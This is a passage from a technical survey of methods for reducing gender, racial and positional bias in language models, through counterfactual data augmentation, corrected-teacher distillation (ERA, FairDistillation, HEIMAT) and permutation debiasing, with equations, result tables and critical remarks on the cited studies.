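They make the argument precise with a linear model. The label $y$ is 1 or −1. Each example has some useful features that people edit ($x_1$), other useful features that nobody edits ($x_2$), and spurious features ($x_s$), with averages $y\mu_1$, $y\mu_2$ and $y\mu_s$. The edited copy has the opposite label, and its $x_1$ moves to match, while $x_2$ and $x_s$ stay where they were. Across originals and copies together,

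$$\mathbb E[y\,x_1]=\mu_1,\qquad \mathbb E[y\,x_2]=\tfrac12(\mu_2-\mu_2)=0,\qquad \mathbb E[y\,x_s]=\tfrac12(\mu_s-\mu_s)=0.$$

The spurious features no longer predict the label, as intended, but neither do the useful features that nobody edited. The model ignores both.

Whether editing helps depends on how much of the useful signal the edits cover. Let $a=\|\mu_1\|^2$ be the share of the useful signal in the edited features, and suppose the spurious signal is as strong as all the useful signal combined. Joshi and He measure error as the mean squared difference from an ideal model that uses every useful feature and no spurious one. They state that editing does more harm than good if $a$ is below about 0.77. Under their assumptions, however, the error works out to $1/6$ without edits and $(1-a)/(2(1+a))$ with them, which would put the threshold at 0.5. With either threshold, edits that cover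 only a small part of the useful signal increase the error.

Their experiments with RoBERTa found the same effect in real text. They trained it on logical inference with 1,400 examples at a time, using either unedited examples or pairs that differed by one type of edit. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Training examples | Tested on replaced words | Tested on inserted words | Tested on negation |
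|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

Training on replaced or inserted words improved performance on the same type of edit and reduced it on the others. Training on replaced phrases, a broader category of edit, did less harm. But on a set of yes-or-no questions, where edited examples made up only a small part of the training data, training on replaced words improved accuracy on every type of edit.

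With the number of examples fixed, adding more types of edit improved accuracy on a different inference dataset. Adding more examples of the existing types was less useful. Edited data beat unedited data below about 2,000 examples but did worse above that. Edits can also create shortcuts. People often turned a true statement into a contradiction by adding "not", which strengthened an existing link between negation and contradiction. On sentences where that link gives the wrong answer, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7%.

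Demographic swaps usually keep the label, so they teach a model to ignore the edited words, but they can also make it rely more on unedited words that predict the label. Suppose a gendered pronoun and a hobby predict an occupation equally well in the data, each with a mean of $y$ and a variance of 1 given the label. Least-squares regression gives each a weight of 1/3. Adding copies with the pronoun swapped and the hobby unchanged reduces the pronoun's weight to zero and raises the hobby's to 1/2. The model now relies more on the hobby, which may itself be a clue to gender. The insurer that priced by car colour had the same problem, as did the word vectors that Gonen and Goldberg examined.

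### Choosing what to edit

FairFlow, from Tokpo and Calders, automatically finds the words to swap. A user supplies one pair, such as "she" and "he". A classifier then searches a corpus for other words whose representations resemble one or the other, and a second network generates a partner for each. After the swap, one model finds words that no longer fit and another replaces them. The system then trains a rewriter on the results. Given the pair "catholic" and "muslim", it changed a conversion to Roman Catholicism into a conversion to Sunni Islam.

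On occupation prediction, the gap between men and women in the rate of correct positive predictions was 0.133 without debiasing, 0.055 with Hall Maudslay and colleagues' handmade list, and 0.057 with FairFlow, which builds its list automatically. The automatic list saves work but doesn't remove more bias. Combining the handmade list with the error correction gave the smallest gap, 0.044.

*COBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) looks for shortcuts more generally. It trains several classifiers on the same task and finds the words that each relies on most. It treats a word that most of the classifiers rely on as relevant to the label, and a word that only a few rely on as a possible shortcut. A language model then breaks the text into subject-predicate-object statements, changes those with relevant words so that the label changes, and keeps those with suspected shortcuts. It writes a new text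 from the resulting statements.

They also tested the method on gender bias, and included the control that Context-CDA lacked, a BERT model further trained on ordinary film reviews. That model had a stereotype score of 58.6, compared with 51.4 when the training also included CoBA's text. On CrowS-Pairs the scores were 59.7 and 52.0. For this test, however, the gendered words came from an existing list, so the result is little evidence that voting can discover a social bias that nobody has listed. Voting also misses any bias that all the classifiers share. If every classifier has learned that reviews mentioning "sequel" tend to be negative, the method will treat "sequel" as a legitimate reason to call a review negative.

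## Distilling from a teacher with corrected gender predictions

In distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as from the training text, and a program can correct those probabilities before the student trains on them. Gupta and colleagues did this for GPT-2 with Equitable Role Alteration (ERA), which combines the teacher's predictions for a text with its predictions for a gender-swapped copy. *Fair Distillation* (Delobelle and Berendt, 2022) changes a different set of predictions, using a rule that BERT must give "he" and "she" equal probability.

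### Combining two predictions

ERA has four steps:

1. Swap the gendered words in a training text, using a word list.
2. Run the teacher on the original and on the swapped copy.
3. At each position, combine the teacher's two next-word distributions into one.
4. Train the student to match the combined distribution.

The two versions must stay aligned so that the program combines predictions for the same place in the sentence. GPT-2 may split a word into more tokens than its partner, so Gupta and colleagues swap sequences of tokens and track which positions correspond. About 78% of the training sequences had something to swap. As is usual with word lists, some swaps were wrong (4.4% in a sample of 500), mostly because a man's name ended up with "she".

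Gupta and colleagues tried four ways of combining the distributions. Let $z$ be the log-probability of a word in the original context and $z'$ its log-probability in the swapped one. Suppose that after "She works as a" the teacher gives "nurse" a probability of 0.6, "engineer" 0.1 and "clerk" 0.3, and that after "He works as a" it gives them 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. These are the student's targets after "She works as a":

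| Operation | Combined score | "nurse" | "engineer" | "clerk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | $z$ | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| max | $\max(z,z')$ | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| mean | $\frac{z+z'}{2}$ | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| expMean | $\log\frac{e^{z}+e^{z'}}{2}$ | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| swap | $z'$ | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The max operation keeps the larger probability for each word, giving 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. These add up to 1.5, so the program divides each by 1.5. The mean operation averages the logarithms of the two probabilities, which amounts to taking the square root of their product. This gives 0.245, 0.245 and 0.3, and dividing each by their total of 0.790 gives the figures in the table. The expMean operation averages the probabilities themselves, which already add up to 1. The swap operation uses the prediction for the other version.

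The first three operations produce the same targets after "He works as a" as after "She works as a", so these targets don't teach the student to treat the two contexts differently. The expMean operation leaves the probability of "clerk", which never depended on gender, at 0.30. The max operation lowers it, and the mean operation raises it because the mean favours words that are fairly likely in both contexts. The swap operation reverses the stereotype instead of equalising the targets, which makes sense only if something else in the training reinforces the original stereotype.

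### Why the text needs correcting too

Combining the teacher's predictions corrects only the KL term of the distillation loss. The cross-entropy term still trains the student to predict the training text, and adding gender-swapped copies balances that text. The KL term is also computed on these copies, but an uncorrected teacher still predicts "nurse" for women and "engineer" for men.

In the three-word example, suppose the words follow "She works as a" in the training text as often as the uncorrected teacher predicts, and the student is trained with Gupta and colleagues' loss, with equal weights on the two terms and ignoring the temperature. If only the teacher is corrected, using expMean, the loss is lowest when the student gives "nurse" a probability of about 0.48 and "engineer" about 0.22. If only swapped text is added, the best values are about 0.48 and 0.21. Either correction alone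 removes roughly half of the original gap. With both corrections, the student's best prediction is 0.35 for both words, because the two terms of the loss then have the same target.

By the same calculation, the swap operation's reversed targets roughly cancel the stereotype when the text is uncorrected, leaving "nurse" at about 0.31 and "engineer" at about 0.36. With balanced text, they would reverse the stereotype. Gupta and colleagues combined only max and expMean with swapped data.

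Another reason to correct the text is that ERA changes the teacher's predictions only after a gendered word. "The nurse said that" contains no gendered word, so the original and swapped versions are identical up to that point, and combining the teacher's predictions for them changes nothing. If the teacher gives "she" a probability of 0.9 there, the student's target is still 0.9. Only the swapped text, in which half of these sentences continue with "he", counteracts that association.

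### Results for GPT-2

The teacher was GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and about 124 million parameters, and the student had 6 layers. Gupta and colleagues initialized the student with weights from every other layer of the teacher and trained it for three epochs on a tenth of OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. Each epoch took 5 to 8 hours on eight V100 GPUs. They left out a third loss term that ordinarily pulls the student's internal representations towards the teacher's, because biased representations are hard to correct.

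To measure bias, they used 10,195 sentence openings about professions from a dataset called BOLD, such as "A flight nurse is a registered". The model completes each sentence, and a program labels the completion as male, female or neutral according to its most strongly gendered word. If a group of professions gets $m$ male and $f$ female completions, its equitability is

$$\min\left(\frac mf,\frac fm\right),$$

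so 1 means equal numbers and 0.5 means that one gender appears twice as often as the other. The table gives the average over 18 groups of professions and the score of the worst group. The perplexity figures are for Wikipedia text, and lower is better.

| Model | Perplexity | Average equitability | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 25.17 | 0.561 | 0.311 |
| Student, plain distillation | 40.88 | 0.492 | 0.237 |
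| Teacher corrected, mean | 40.91 | 0.499 | 0.242 |
| Teacher corrected, max | 41.11 | 0.565 | 0.313 |
| Teacher corrected, expMean | 41.11 | 0.576 | 0.321 |
| Teacher corrected, swap | 41.22 | 0.587 | 0.303 |
| Swapped text added | 40.93 | 0.748 | 0.497 |
| Swapped text and expMean | 41.73 | 0.892 | 0.693 |
| Swapped text and max | 41.73 | 0.901 | 0.713 |
| Plain distillation, then fine-tuning on swapped text | 41.63 | 0.869 | 0.632 |

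Plain distillation made the model slightly more biased than its teacher, though distillation does not always do this. Correcting only the teacher did little more than undo that increase. Adding swapped text reduced bias much more and barely raised perplexity. Using both raised average equitability to 0.901, or about ten completions of one gender for every nine of the other, and raised perplexity by 0.85.

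Swapped text probably did so much better than a corrected teacher because BOLD's prompts mention a profession and leave the model to supply the gender, and ERA doesn't correct the teacher's predictions in that direction. Prompts such as "She works as a" might have shown a larger benefit from correcting the teacher.

It is harder to explain why adding a corrected teacher to the swapped text added another 0.15. Once a completion contains "she", the corrected teacher makes "he" and "his" more likely in the rest of it, so some completions may mix pronouns. A program that labels a text by its most strongly gendered word could assign these completions to either gender. Gupta and colleagues don't report how often pronouns changed partway through.

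The last row of the table is the most important comparison for a developer. That model first went through ordinary distillation, then trained on original and swapped text without a teacher, and it reached 0.869 at a similar perplexity. It had an advantage because it started from a published student distilled on the whole corpus instead of a tenth of it. Still, finishing training without a teacher seems to provide most of the benefit of correcting the teacher. The reported errors cover repeated text generation, not repeated training, so it is unclear whether a difference of 0.03 would hold if the models were retrained with a new random seed.

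Gupta and colleagues also used the method with GPT-2 small as both teacher and student, so the model didn't get smaller. Correcting only the teacher with max lowered equitability to 0.489, from 0.561 in the original model. They suggest that the uncorrected text dominated the training. Equitability reached 0.821 with swapped text and an uncorrected teacher, and 0.884 with both corrections. Ordinary fine-tuning on swapped text reached 0.899, so the teacher wasn't necessary for reducing bias here. The corrected teacher did help preserve the model's language ability, as perplexity was 27.61 with both corrections and 28.56 with ordinary fine-tuning.

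Four volunteers rated the quality of completions for 300 prompts on a scale from 1 to 6, and the average rating was slightly lower for the ERA version (2.71) than for the original GPT-2 small (3.01).

### Where the improvement did not carry over

The completions became fairer, but the internal representations did not. Gupta and colleagues tested these representations with the Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), which calculates WEAT effect sizes for words in many different sentences and pools them. A pooled effect size of zero means no association.

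| Model | Names and career or family | Gender and maths or arts | Gender and science or arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, plain distillation | 0.314 | 0.311 | −0.065 |
| Teacher corrected, max | 0.245 | 0.223 | −0.113 |
| Swapped text added | 0.366 | 0.274 | 0.016 |
| Both | 0.532 | 0.352 | 0.260 |

The student with the most balanced completions had the strongest associations of the four on all three tests. Correcting only the teacher barely helped with completions, but it reduced the associations on two of the tests.

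Predicting occupations from biographies gave no better result. The difference between men and women in the rate of correct positive predictions was 0.100 after plain distillation and 0.102 with both corrections. Deleting words such as "he" and "Mrs" from the biographies lowered it to 0.066 with almost no loss of accuracy, so a much simpler remedy was available for that task. For this experiment, they kept the language model's weights fixed and trained only a small classifier on its representations. The classifier learned from unbalanced biographies, and nothing in ERA prevents it from using whatever information about gender the representations still contain. (Bias measures often disagree in this way.)

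Gupta and colleagues also tried the method on race, with four groups: African, Asian, European and Hispanic Americans. Names and racial terms don't have one-to-one counterparts across these groups, so the program replaced each with a random one from another group. It chose first names and surnames separately, which sometimes produced mismatched names. The researchers then used a classifier to label each generated text as portraying its subject positively or negatively, and calculated the ratio of positive to negative texts for each group.

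| Model | African | Asian | European | Hispanic | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 1.219 | 1.653 | 1.364 | 1.049 | 0.258 |
| Both corrections | 1.056 | 1.404 | 1.145 | 0.870 | 0.222 |

Gupta and colleagues label the second row as having no swapped text, but its position and their discussion suggest that it shows the combined method. They call the spread a variance, though the figures match a standard deviation. The spread fell by 14%, an improvement they describe as promising but not substantial.

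Even that may be too favorable. The ratio fell for every group, so the texts became less positive about everyone, and smaller ratios naturally have a smaller spread. In relative terms, the groups were no closer together, since the Asian ratio was 1.58 times the Hispanic one before the corrections and 1.61 times afterwards.

### Rules about equally likely words

Delobelle and Berendt designed FairDistillation to avoid both retraining a large model and enlarging its training data. The method leaves the text unchanged and runs the teacher, a masked language model such as BERT, only once. Before the student trains on the teacher's prediction for a hidden word, a program finds the probabilities of words that ought to be equally likely and replaces each with their average.

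Suppose the teacher gives "he" a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.2 for "[blank] is a doctor". The rule changes both to 0.4. Their total remains 0.8, so the other words' probabilities don't need to change. The program applies the rule at every position, using a small lookup table. The student then trains on the corrected predictions and on the original task of guessing the hidden word. Delobelle and Berendt left the second task uncorrected because they thought the actual word in context might still be a useful signal. As with ERA's corrected teacher, half of the training therefore still pushes the student towards the old association.

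The students had 6 layers instead of 12 and began with random weights, so that they would not inherit the teacher's biased ones. For Dutch, Delobelle and Berendt used 1GB of web text, 2.5% of the teacher's training data, and trained for three epochs of about 40 hours each on a single consumer graphics card. Ordinary distillation took the same time, so the rules themselves added very little training time. The English student needed three epochs of 70 hours each on four V100 GPUs, or about 840 GPU-hours. ERA took between 120 and 192 GPU-hours, but the two projects used different models and amounts of text, so this doesn't show that ERA is the more efficient method.

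They measured bias in several ways. The log probability bias score (LPBS) compares a pronoun's probability in a sentence about a profession with its probability when the profession is hidden too:

$$\text{LPBS}=\log\frac{P(\text{he}\mid\text{profession})}{P(\text{he}\mid\text{profession hidden})}-\log\frac{P(\text{she}\mid\text{profession})}{P(\text{she}\mid\text{profession hidden})}.$$

Dividing by the second probability removes any general preference for "he". The English test uses well-paid professions, and a positive score means that the model favours "he" for them. The second measure is a simplified version of DisCo that compares the probabilities of the model's completions instead of counting the ones that depend on gender. The Dutch results also include how many places higher or lower "she" ranks than "he" among the model's guesses.

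| Model | LPBS, English | DisCo, English | LPBS, Dutch | DisCo, Dutch | Rank of "she" against "he", Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.16 | −0.48 | 1.13 | −0.29 | −7.47 |
| Ordinary distillation | −0.27 | −0.55 | −0.45 | −0.41 | −6.66 |
| FairDistillation | −0.16 | 0.25 | 1.14 | −0.08 | −3.98 |

If zero is the ideal, FairDistillation improved on the teacher in four of the five columns. The paper says lower DisCo scores are better, but its simplified version can be negative, and on that reading the English score got worse. In Dutch, the teacher ranked "she" above "he" for only one profession, and the student did so for 15.

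But ordinary distillation had already brought the English LPBS most of the way to zero, and the rules moved it only slightly closer. The English comparison is also inexact, because Delobelle and Berendt used a published student, DistilBERT, which had different training text and starting weights.

The Dutch LPBS score is the strangest result. A student that copied the corrected teacher exactly would give "he" and "she" equal probabilities in every sentence and score zero. The actual student scored 1.14, no better than the uncorrected teacher and much worse than an ordinary distilled model. Delobelle and Berendt argue that the rules removed the general preference for "he", which LPBS ignores, while the uncorrected training task let the student keep the links between pronouns and particular professions. They add that some of these links are legitimate because some Dutch profession names are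 gendered. This explanation is plausible, but it would mean that the rules failed to remove the associations that ERA and ordinary word-swapping target.

The effect on other tasks was mixed too:

| Task | Teacher | Ordinary distillation | FairDistillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English film reviews, sentiment | 93.5 | 92.8 | 85.5 |
| English inference (MNLI) | 84.0 | 82.2 | 80.1 |
| English grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 52.1 | 51.3 | 38.5 |
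| Dutch book reviews, sentiment | 94.4 | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| Dutch named entities | 89.1 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| Dutch inference | 84.2 | 83.4 | 82.4 |

In Dutch, the student did about as well as an ordinary distilled model, so the rules seem to have done little harm. In English, it scored 7 points lower than DistilBERT on film reviews and 13 lower on grammar. Delobelle and Berendt point out that they fine-tuned on 20,000 film reviews instead of 25,000, but that difference seems too small to explain the 7-point loss. Another possible cause is that the student started from random weights, while DistilBERT took its starting weights from the teacher. Training the same English student once with the rules and once without would be a fair test of their effect.

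They also tried French, where both bias scores moved closer to zero and accuracy on an inference task fell from 82.5 to 75.6. They treat this as exploratory because neither is a native speaker. For example, the feminine form of a French job title can mean a woman who does the job or the wife of a man who does.

### Opposite directions of the same association

ERA's corrected teacher addresses stereotyped predictions of occupation from gender, while FairDistillation's rules address predictions of gender from occupation. After "She works as a", ERA makes "nurse" and "engineer" equally likely. FairDistillation leaves that prediction unchanged because neither word is in its rules, but it makes "he" and "she" equally likely in "The nurse said that [blank] was late". ERA can't correct that second sentence because it has no gendered word to swap. An engineer could apply both corrections to the same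 teacher, though neither paper tries this. ERA's swapped text covers both directions, which may be why it contributed so much of the improvement.

ERA corrects the whole vocabulary at once, so nobody has to list the professions, adjectives or hobbies that a model might associate with women. It needs a list of gendered words and a second run of the teacher. FairDistillation needs only a list of words to equalise, but each must be a single token. This works for pronouns, but many names, especially those of minority groups, consist of several tokens because a model's vocabulary is built around frequent words. Extending the rules to race would therefore be difficult.

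Both methods also interfere with ordinary grammar. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) proposes editing a model's parameters so that "he" and "she" are about equally likely after "The salesperson laughed because", but "he" remains much more likely after "The king laughed because". FairDistillation's rule makes the pronouns equally likely in both sentences. ERA combines the king's sentence with the queen's, so if the teacher gives "he" a probability of 0.8 after "king" and "she" a probability of 0.8 after "queen", the max operation makes the pronouns equally likely after either word.

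The cross-entropy term limits the damage. Swapped text is particularly useful here because a program that changes "king" to "queen" also changes "he" to "she", so the model learns the correct agreement from both copies while the link between pronoun and profession disappears. A model trained on FairDistillation's uncorrected text also learns agreement, but it learns the stereotypes too. Delobelle and Berendt tried more complex rules written in a logic programming language, but these were too slow, often taking more than half a second per training example. They suggest that later versions could take context into account.

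Neither paper tested its students on multiple-choice questions about people. The results of such a test would need careful interpretation, because Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, found that the bias scores of small distilled models partly reflect how readily they choose "unknown".

### Choosing the target, and doing without a teacher

One definition of an unbiased model is that it gives "he" and "she" equal probability. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) lets the developer choose between equal proportions and real-world ones. It fine-tunes a model with a KL loss that pulls its probabilities for gender and profession towards the chosen target, and reports that this works for three masked models and two next-word models. Only the masked models also needed an ordinary language-modelling loss to preserve their abilities.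 Choosing the target is still a value judgement, but the developer has to make it explicitly.

A program can also combine the predictions while the model is in use. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) describes an earlier method that does this, CAFIE, which finds the sensitive words in a prompt, builds alternative versions of the prompt and evens out the next-word probabilities across them. CAFIE is similar to ERA without a student model. It avoids retraining but needs predictions for several versions of the prompt for every word it produces, whereas ERA needs the extra runs only during training.

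Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, removed the separate teacher in another way. Their method, HEIMAT, first uses simple templates to find groups that a model associates with a situation. It then builds prompts that differ only in the group and fine-tunes the model until its predictions for them agree. If $p_1,\dots,p_n$ are the predictions for $n$ groups, the loss is

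$$\mathcal L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_i\,\|\,\bar p\big),\qquad \bar p=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}p_j.$$

The average $\bar p$ extends ERA's expMean to any number of groups. For the predictions about nurses, engineers and clerks, the loss starts at about 0.20 and falls to zero when the predictions for "she" and "he" are the same.

Lan and colleagues report these scores, where 50 is ideal:

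| Model | CrowS-Pairs, gender | CrowS-Pairs, race | StereoSet, gender | StereoSet, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.0 | 58.1 | 60.3 | 57.0 |
| BERT with HEIMAT | 50.0 | 47.5 | 52.7 | 53.7 |
| GPT-2 | 56.9 | 59.7 | 65.6 | 61.6 |
| GPT-2 with HEIMAT | 52.5 | 53.3 | 54.1 | 54.6 |
| Llama-2 | 60.3 | 67.6 | 70.6 | 63.0 |
| Llama-2 with HEIMAT | 54.1 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 53.2 |

The improvement is consistent, and unlike ERA's it extends to race. However, the loss only requires the predictions to agree with one another, so a model that gave the same useless answer for every group would have a loss of zero. A fixed teacher also provides predictions for the student to match. StereoSet's language modelling score would help to detect this problem, but Lan and colleagues report only the stereotype score. Average scores on the language-understanding tasks in GLUE fell by about half a point or less,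 which provides some reassurance, but BERT and GPT-2 received further training on each task before the test, which could have repaired some damage.

They argue that the benefits also spread to kinds of bias they didn't train on. In BERT, the score for religion went from 71.4 to 43.8 and the score for sexual orientation from 67.9 to 45.2, both closer to 50 than before. But the score for age rose from 55.2 to 63.2. In a French model, the score for disability rose from 62.1 to 77.3, and even the score for race, which they did train on, moved further from 50, from 53.0 to 41.7. These categories are small enough that some of the changes, including the improvements, could be due to chance.

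Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't tell stereotypes from harmless associations, such as Christians being more likely than others to appear in churches.

### A teacher that cannot hear gender

The most recent attempt applies the idea to speech. Language models that process audio directly can infer a speaker's gender from the voice, which may change their answers. In *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods*, Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher (2026) wanted a model that could still identify a speaker's gender when asked, but whose answers would not otherwise depend on it.

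They first made a gender-unaware copy of each model by attaching a classifier that predicts the speaker's gender from the audio component's output, and training the audio component to make the classifier fail. They then trained a new copy of the original model to match the original's predictions on general audio tasks and the gender-unaware model's predictions on questions that invite a stereotype, such as what the speaker is doing in a kindergarten.

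To measure bias, they asked each model to choose which of two words, such as "collaborative" or "independent", better described a speaker. The table gives the log odds ratio, where zero means the choice did not depend on the voice. A value of 0.40 means the odds of choosing the stereotypically masculine word are about 1.5 times as high for a man's voice as for a woman's.

| Model | Original | Gender-unaware teacher | Student |
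|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Only Qwen2-Audio became much less biased, and its accuracy at identifying gender fell from 81.5% to 70.4%. The other two students could still identify gender almost as well as the originals, but their small improvements in bias may be misleading. Al Ali and colleagues saved 80 versions of each student and, among those that kept their other abilities, reported the one with the lowest score on this same bias test. About 86% of the saved versions of Qwen3-Omni and 84% of those of Nemotron were more biased than the original model. Selecting the lowest score from so many versions could produce an apparent improvement of 0.02 or 0.04 even if the training had no useful effect.

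The gender-unaware Qwen3-Omni teacher called 95.5% of speakers female, so its accuracy was near chance. The Nemotron version declined to answer 37% of the time but was right in 81% of the cases it did answer, so it could evidently still detect gender. Such errors may matter a good deal, because *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that a student can amplify the bias that remains in a partly debiased teacher.

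Al Ali and colleagues mainly blame the general audio task data. Its answers are short and confident, which rewards a model for making assumptions, and some are openly stereotyped, such as the claim that a speaker's female gender gives the message a "nurturing and gentle tone". They had generated new answers with the original models, but the questions still encouraged brief guesses. The data also had only 34 different prompts about stereotypes, repeated over many recordings. They think a carefully written set of about 15,000 examples would work better, which is a realistic size for a future experiment.

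## Training on reordered answer options

A program that reorders the options of a multiple-choice question can always determine the new correct answer, whereas rewriting someone's gender sometimes changes the correct label. The order of the options should also have no effect on which one the model chooses, so nobody has to decide what an unbiased model would say.

A question with four options has 24 possible orders, so researchers can train or test on all of them, whereas nobody can list every way of describing a person. Reordering can make options such as "all of the above" or "both A and C" wrong because they refer to other options by position, but a program can find most of these and skip them.

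### How much the order still matters

In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question, putting every correct answer in slot A, then in B, C and D. When models answered directly, the accuracy gap between the best and worst slots was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 for the much larger GPT-5.2. Adding five example questions with answers to the prompt widened Qwen3-1.7B's gap to 56.9 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually narrowed the gap, and models trained to reason at length were almost unaffected by the answer's position.

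The gaps were often larger in languages other than English. Even with step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, compared with 3.6 in English.

A small gap can also mean that the test was too easy. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a finding by Tamba that position bias is detectable only when a model gets roughly 60 to 95% of the answers right. Most of the training experiments below use models with 13 billion parameters or fewer, in which position bias is generally worse.

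### Permutation sensitivity and positional bias

Does the model change its answer when the options move, or does it favour a particular slot? Liusie, Fathullah and Gales (2024), in *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing*, measure these separately. Let $P(a\mid x,\sigma)$ be the probability a model gives to answer $a$ of question $x$ when the options are in order $\sigma$. Permutation sensitivity is the average distance $D$ between the model's distributions over answers in two randomly chosen orders:

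$$ps(x)=\mathbb E_{\sigma,\sigma'}\Big[D\big(P(\cdot\mid x,\sigma),\,P(\cdot\mid x,\sigma')\big)\Big].$$

Positional bias is the distance between the model's average distribution over the labels $w$ (A, B and so on) and the uniform distribution $U$:

$$pb(x)=D\big(\mathbb E_\sigma[P(w\mid x,\sigma)],\,U\big).$$

Suppose a question has two options, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The wrong option gets the remaining 0.2 and 0.6, so the model picks whichever option comes first and is right in only one of the two orders.

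If $D$ is the sum of the absolute differences, which fits Liusie and colleagues' published figures, the distributions over answers in the two orders are 0.8 apart. Two randomly chosen orders are the same half the time, so the permutation sensitivity is 0.4. The first slot gets an average probability of 0.7 and the second gets 0.3, so the positional bias is also 0.4.

For a single question with two options, these measures are always equal. With three options, the positional bias can be zero while the permutation sensitivity is high. For example, a model could always pick option $a$ in the orders $abc$, $bca$ and $cab$, and always pick option $b$ in the orders $acb$, $cba$ and $bac$. It picks each slot in two of the six orders, so it has no positional bias, yet its answer depends entirely on the order. A model with zero permutation sensitivity must also have zero positional bias, because if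 it gives each answer the same probability in every order, it gives each slot the same average probability.

The difference between positional bias and permutation sensitivity matters in practice because prior matching, the correction that needs the least compute, only addresses positional bias. It multiplies the probability of each label by a fixed weight so that every label is equally likely on average. On a set of difficult science questions (ARC-Challenge), prior matching lowered the positional bias of Llama-2-7B from 0.24 to 0.05, but permutation sensitivity only fell from 0.67 to 0.63 and accuracy stayed at 58.5%.

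### Averaging over every order

Permutation debiasing removes both problems by averaging the probability of each answer over all $K!$ orders of the $K$ options:

$$\bar P(a\mid x)=\mathbb E_\sigma\big[P(a\mid x,\sigma)\big].$$

In the two-option example, the correct answer gets an average of 0.6, so the averaged model picks it in either order. On the same science questions, averaging raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7B to 64.3%. The benefit depends on how biased the model was. On RACE++, a set of reading-comprehension questions from English exams in China, averaging raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 61.2% to 68.3%, but FlanT5-11B's only from 88.8% to 88.9%.

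The order of the options hardly affected FlanT5 on multiple-choice exams, probably because it had been trained on many of them. But its permutation sensitivity was 0.42 when it compared two summaries for coherence, against 0.10 on RACE++, so learning to ignore order in one task evidently doesn't guarantee the same in another.

Running a large model once for every order is expensive, so Liusie and colleagues use the averaged model as a teacher and train a small student to reproduce its answers in a single run. The loss is

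$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x,\sigma}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\bar P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\sigma)\big)\Big].$$

The student receives each question with its answer options in some order $\sigma$, but its target is the same for every order. Training doesn't require the correct answers, although the researchers used them to choose which saved version of each student to test.

They also tried a small error-correcting student, which receives the question and one answer from the large, biased model. If the large model picked A, for example, the program adds "Prediction: A" to the student's input. The student learns to turn that answer into the averaged distribution. After training, answering each question takes one run of each model.

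Many commercial models return text without probabilities. In that case, a program can shuffle the options at random, ask for an answer, record which option it was, and repeat. In the two-option example, the correct answer would come up 80% of the time in one order and 40% in the other, or 60% overall, which is exactly the teacher's probability. With $N$ sampled answers $\tilde a_1,\dots,\tilde a_N$, the loss becomes

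$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P_\theta(\tilde a_i\mid x,\sigma),$$

which differs from the KL loss, on average, only by a constant that doesn't affect training. Putting the student first in the KL divergence, as Gupta and colleagues do, would not allow this shortcut.

### How well the students did

The students were RoBERTa and DeBERTa models with 110 million parameters (base) or 330 million (large). Their teachers were Llama-2-7B for RACE++ and FlanT5-11B for SummEval, a dataset of machine-written summaries that people have rated. The table gives accuracy in per cent; guessing would score 25 on RACE++ and 50 on coherence.

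| System | RACE++ | SummEval, coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, one order | 61.2 | 61.6 |
| Teacher, averaged over all orders | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| RoBERTa-base, distilled | 26.7 | 61.5 |
| RoBERTa-base, error-correcting | 61.4 | 66.4 |
| DeBERTa-large, distilled | 47.9 | 65.1 |
| DeBERTa-large, error-correcting | 68.1 | 66.1 |

On coherence, DeBERTa-large beat the biased teacher without needing it at inference. Its permutation sensitivity was 0.04, compared with 0.42 for the teacher. Results varied for other summary qualities. On fluency it even beat the averaged teacher, 64.9% to 61.4%, but on factual consistency it scored 71.5%, only a point above the biased teacher and far below the averaged teacher's 79.7%.

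On RACE++, three of the four distilled students scored close to chance. DeBERTa-base had an accuracy of 26.9%, so its low permutation sensitivity of 0.05 is weak evidence of debiasing. A model that gives every option the same probability can't be sensitive to their order.

Liusie and colleagues conclude that the students were too weak for the task. I doubt this is the whole explanation. BERT-base, an older and generally weaker model, reached 45.6% with the same kind of distillation, while RoBERTa-base stayed at 26.7%. DeBERTa-large averaged 47.9% over four training runs with a standard deviation of 21.0, which would fit two runs at about 27% and two at about 69%. Some of the students may have failed to start learning. If so, a more stable training procedure could remove the need to run the large model after training.

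Error correction worked reliably on RACE++, and DeBERTa-large almost matched the averaged teacher. But the student's permutation sensitivity was still 0.25, down from the teacher's 0.67. The remaining sensitivity is understandable because the student's input includes an answer that the biased model gave for one particular order.

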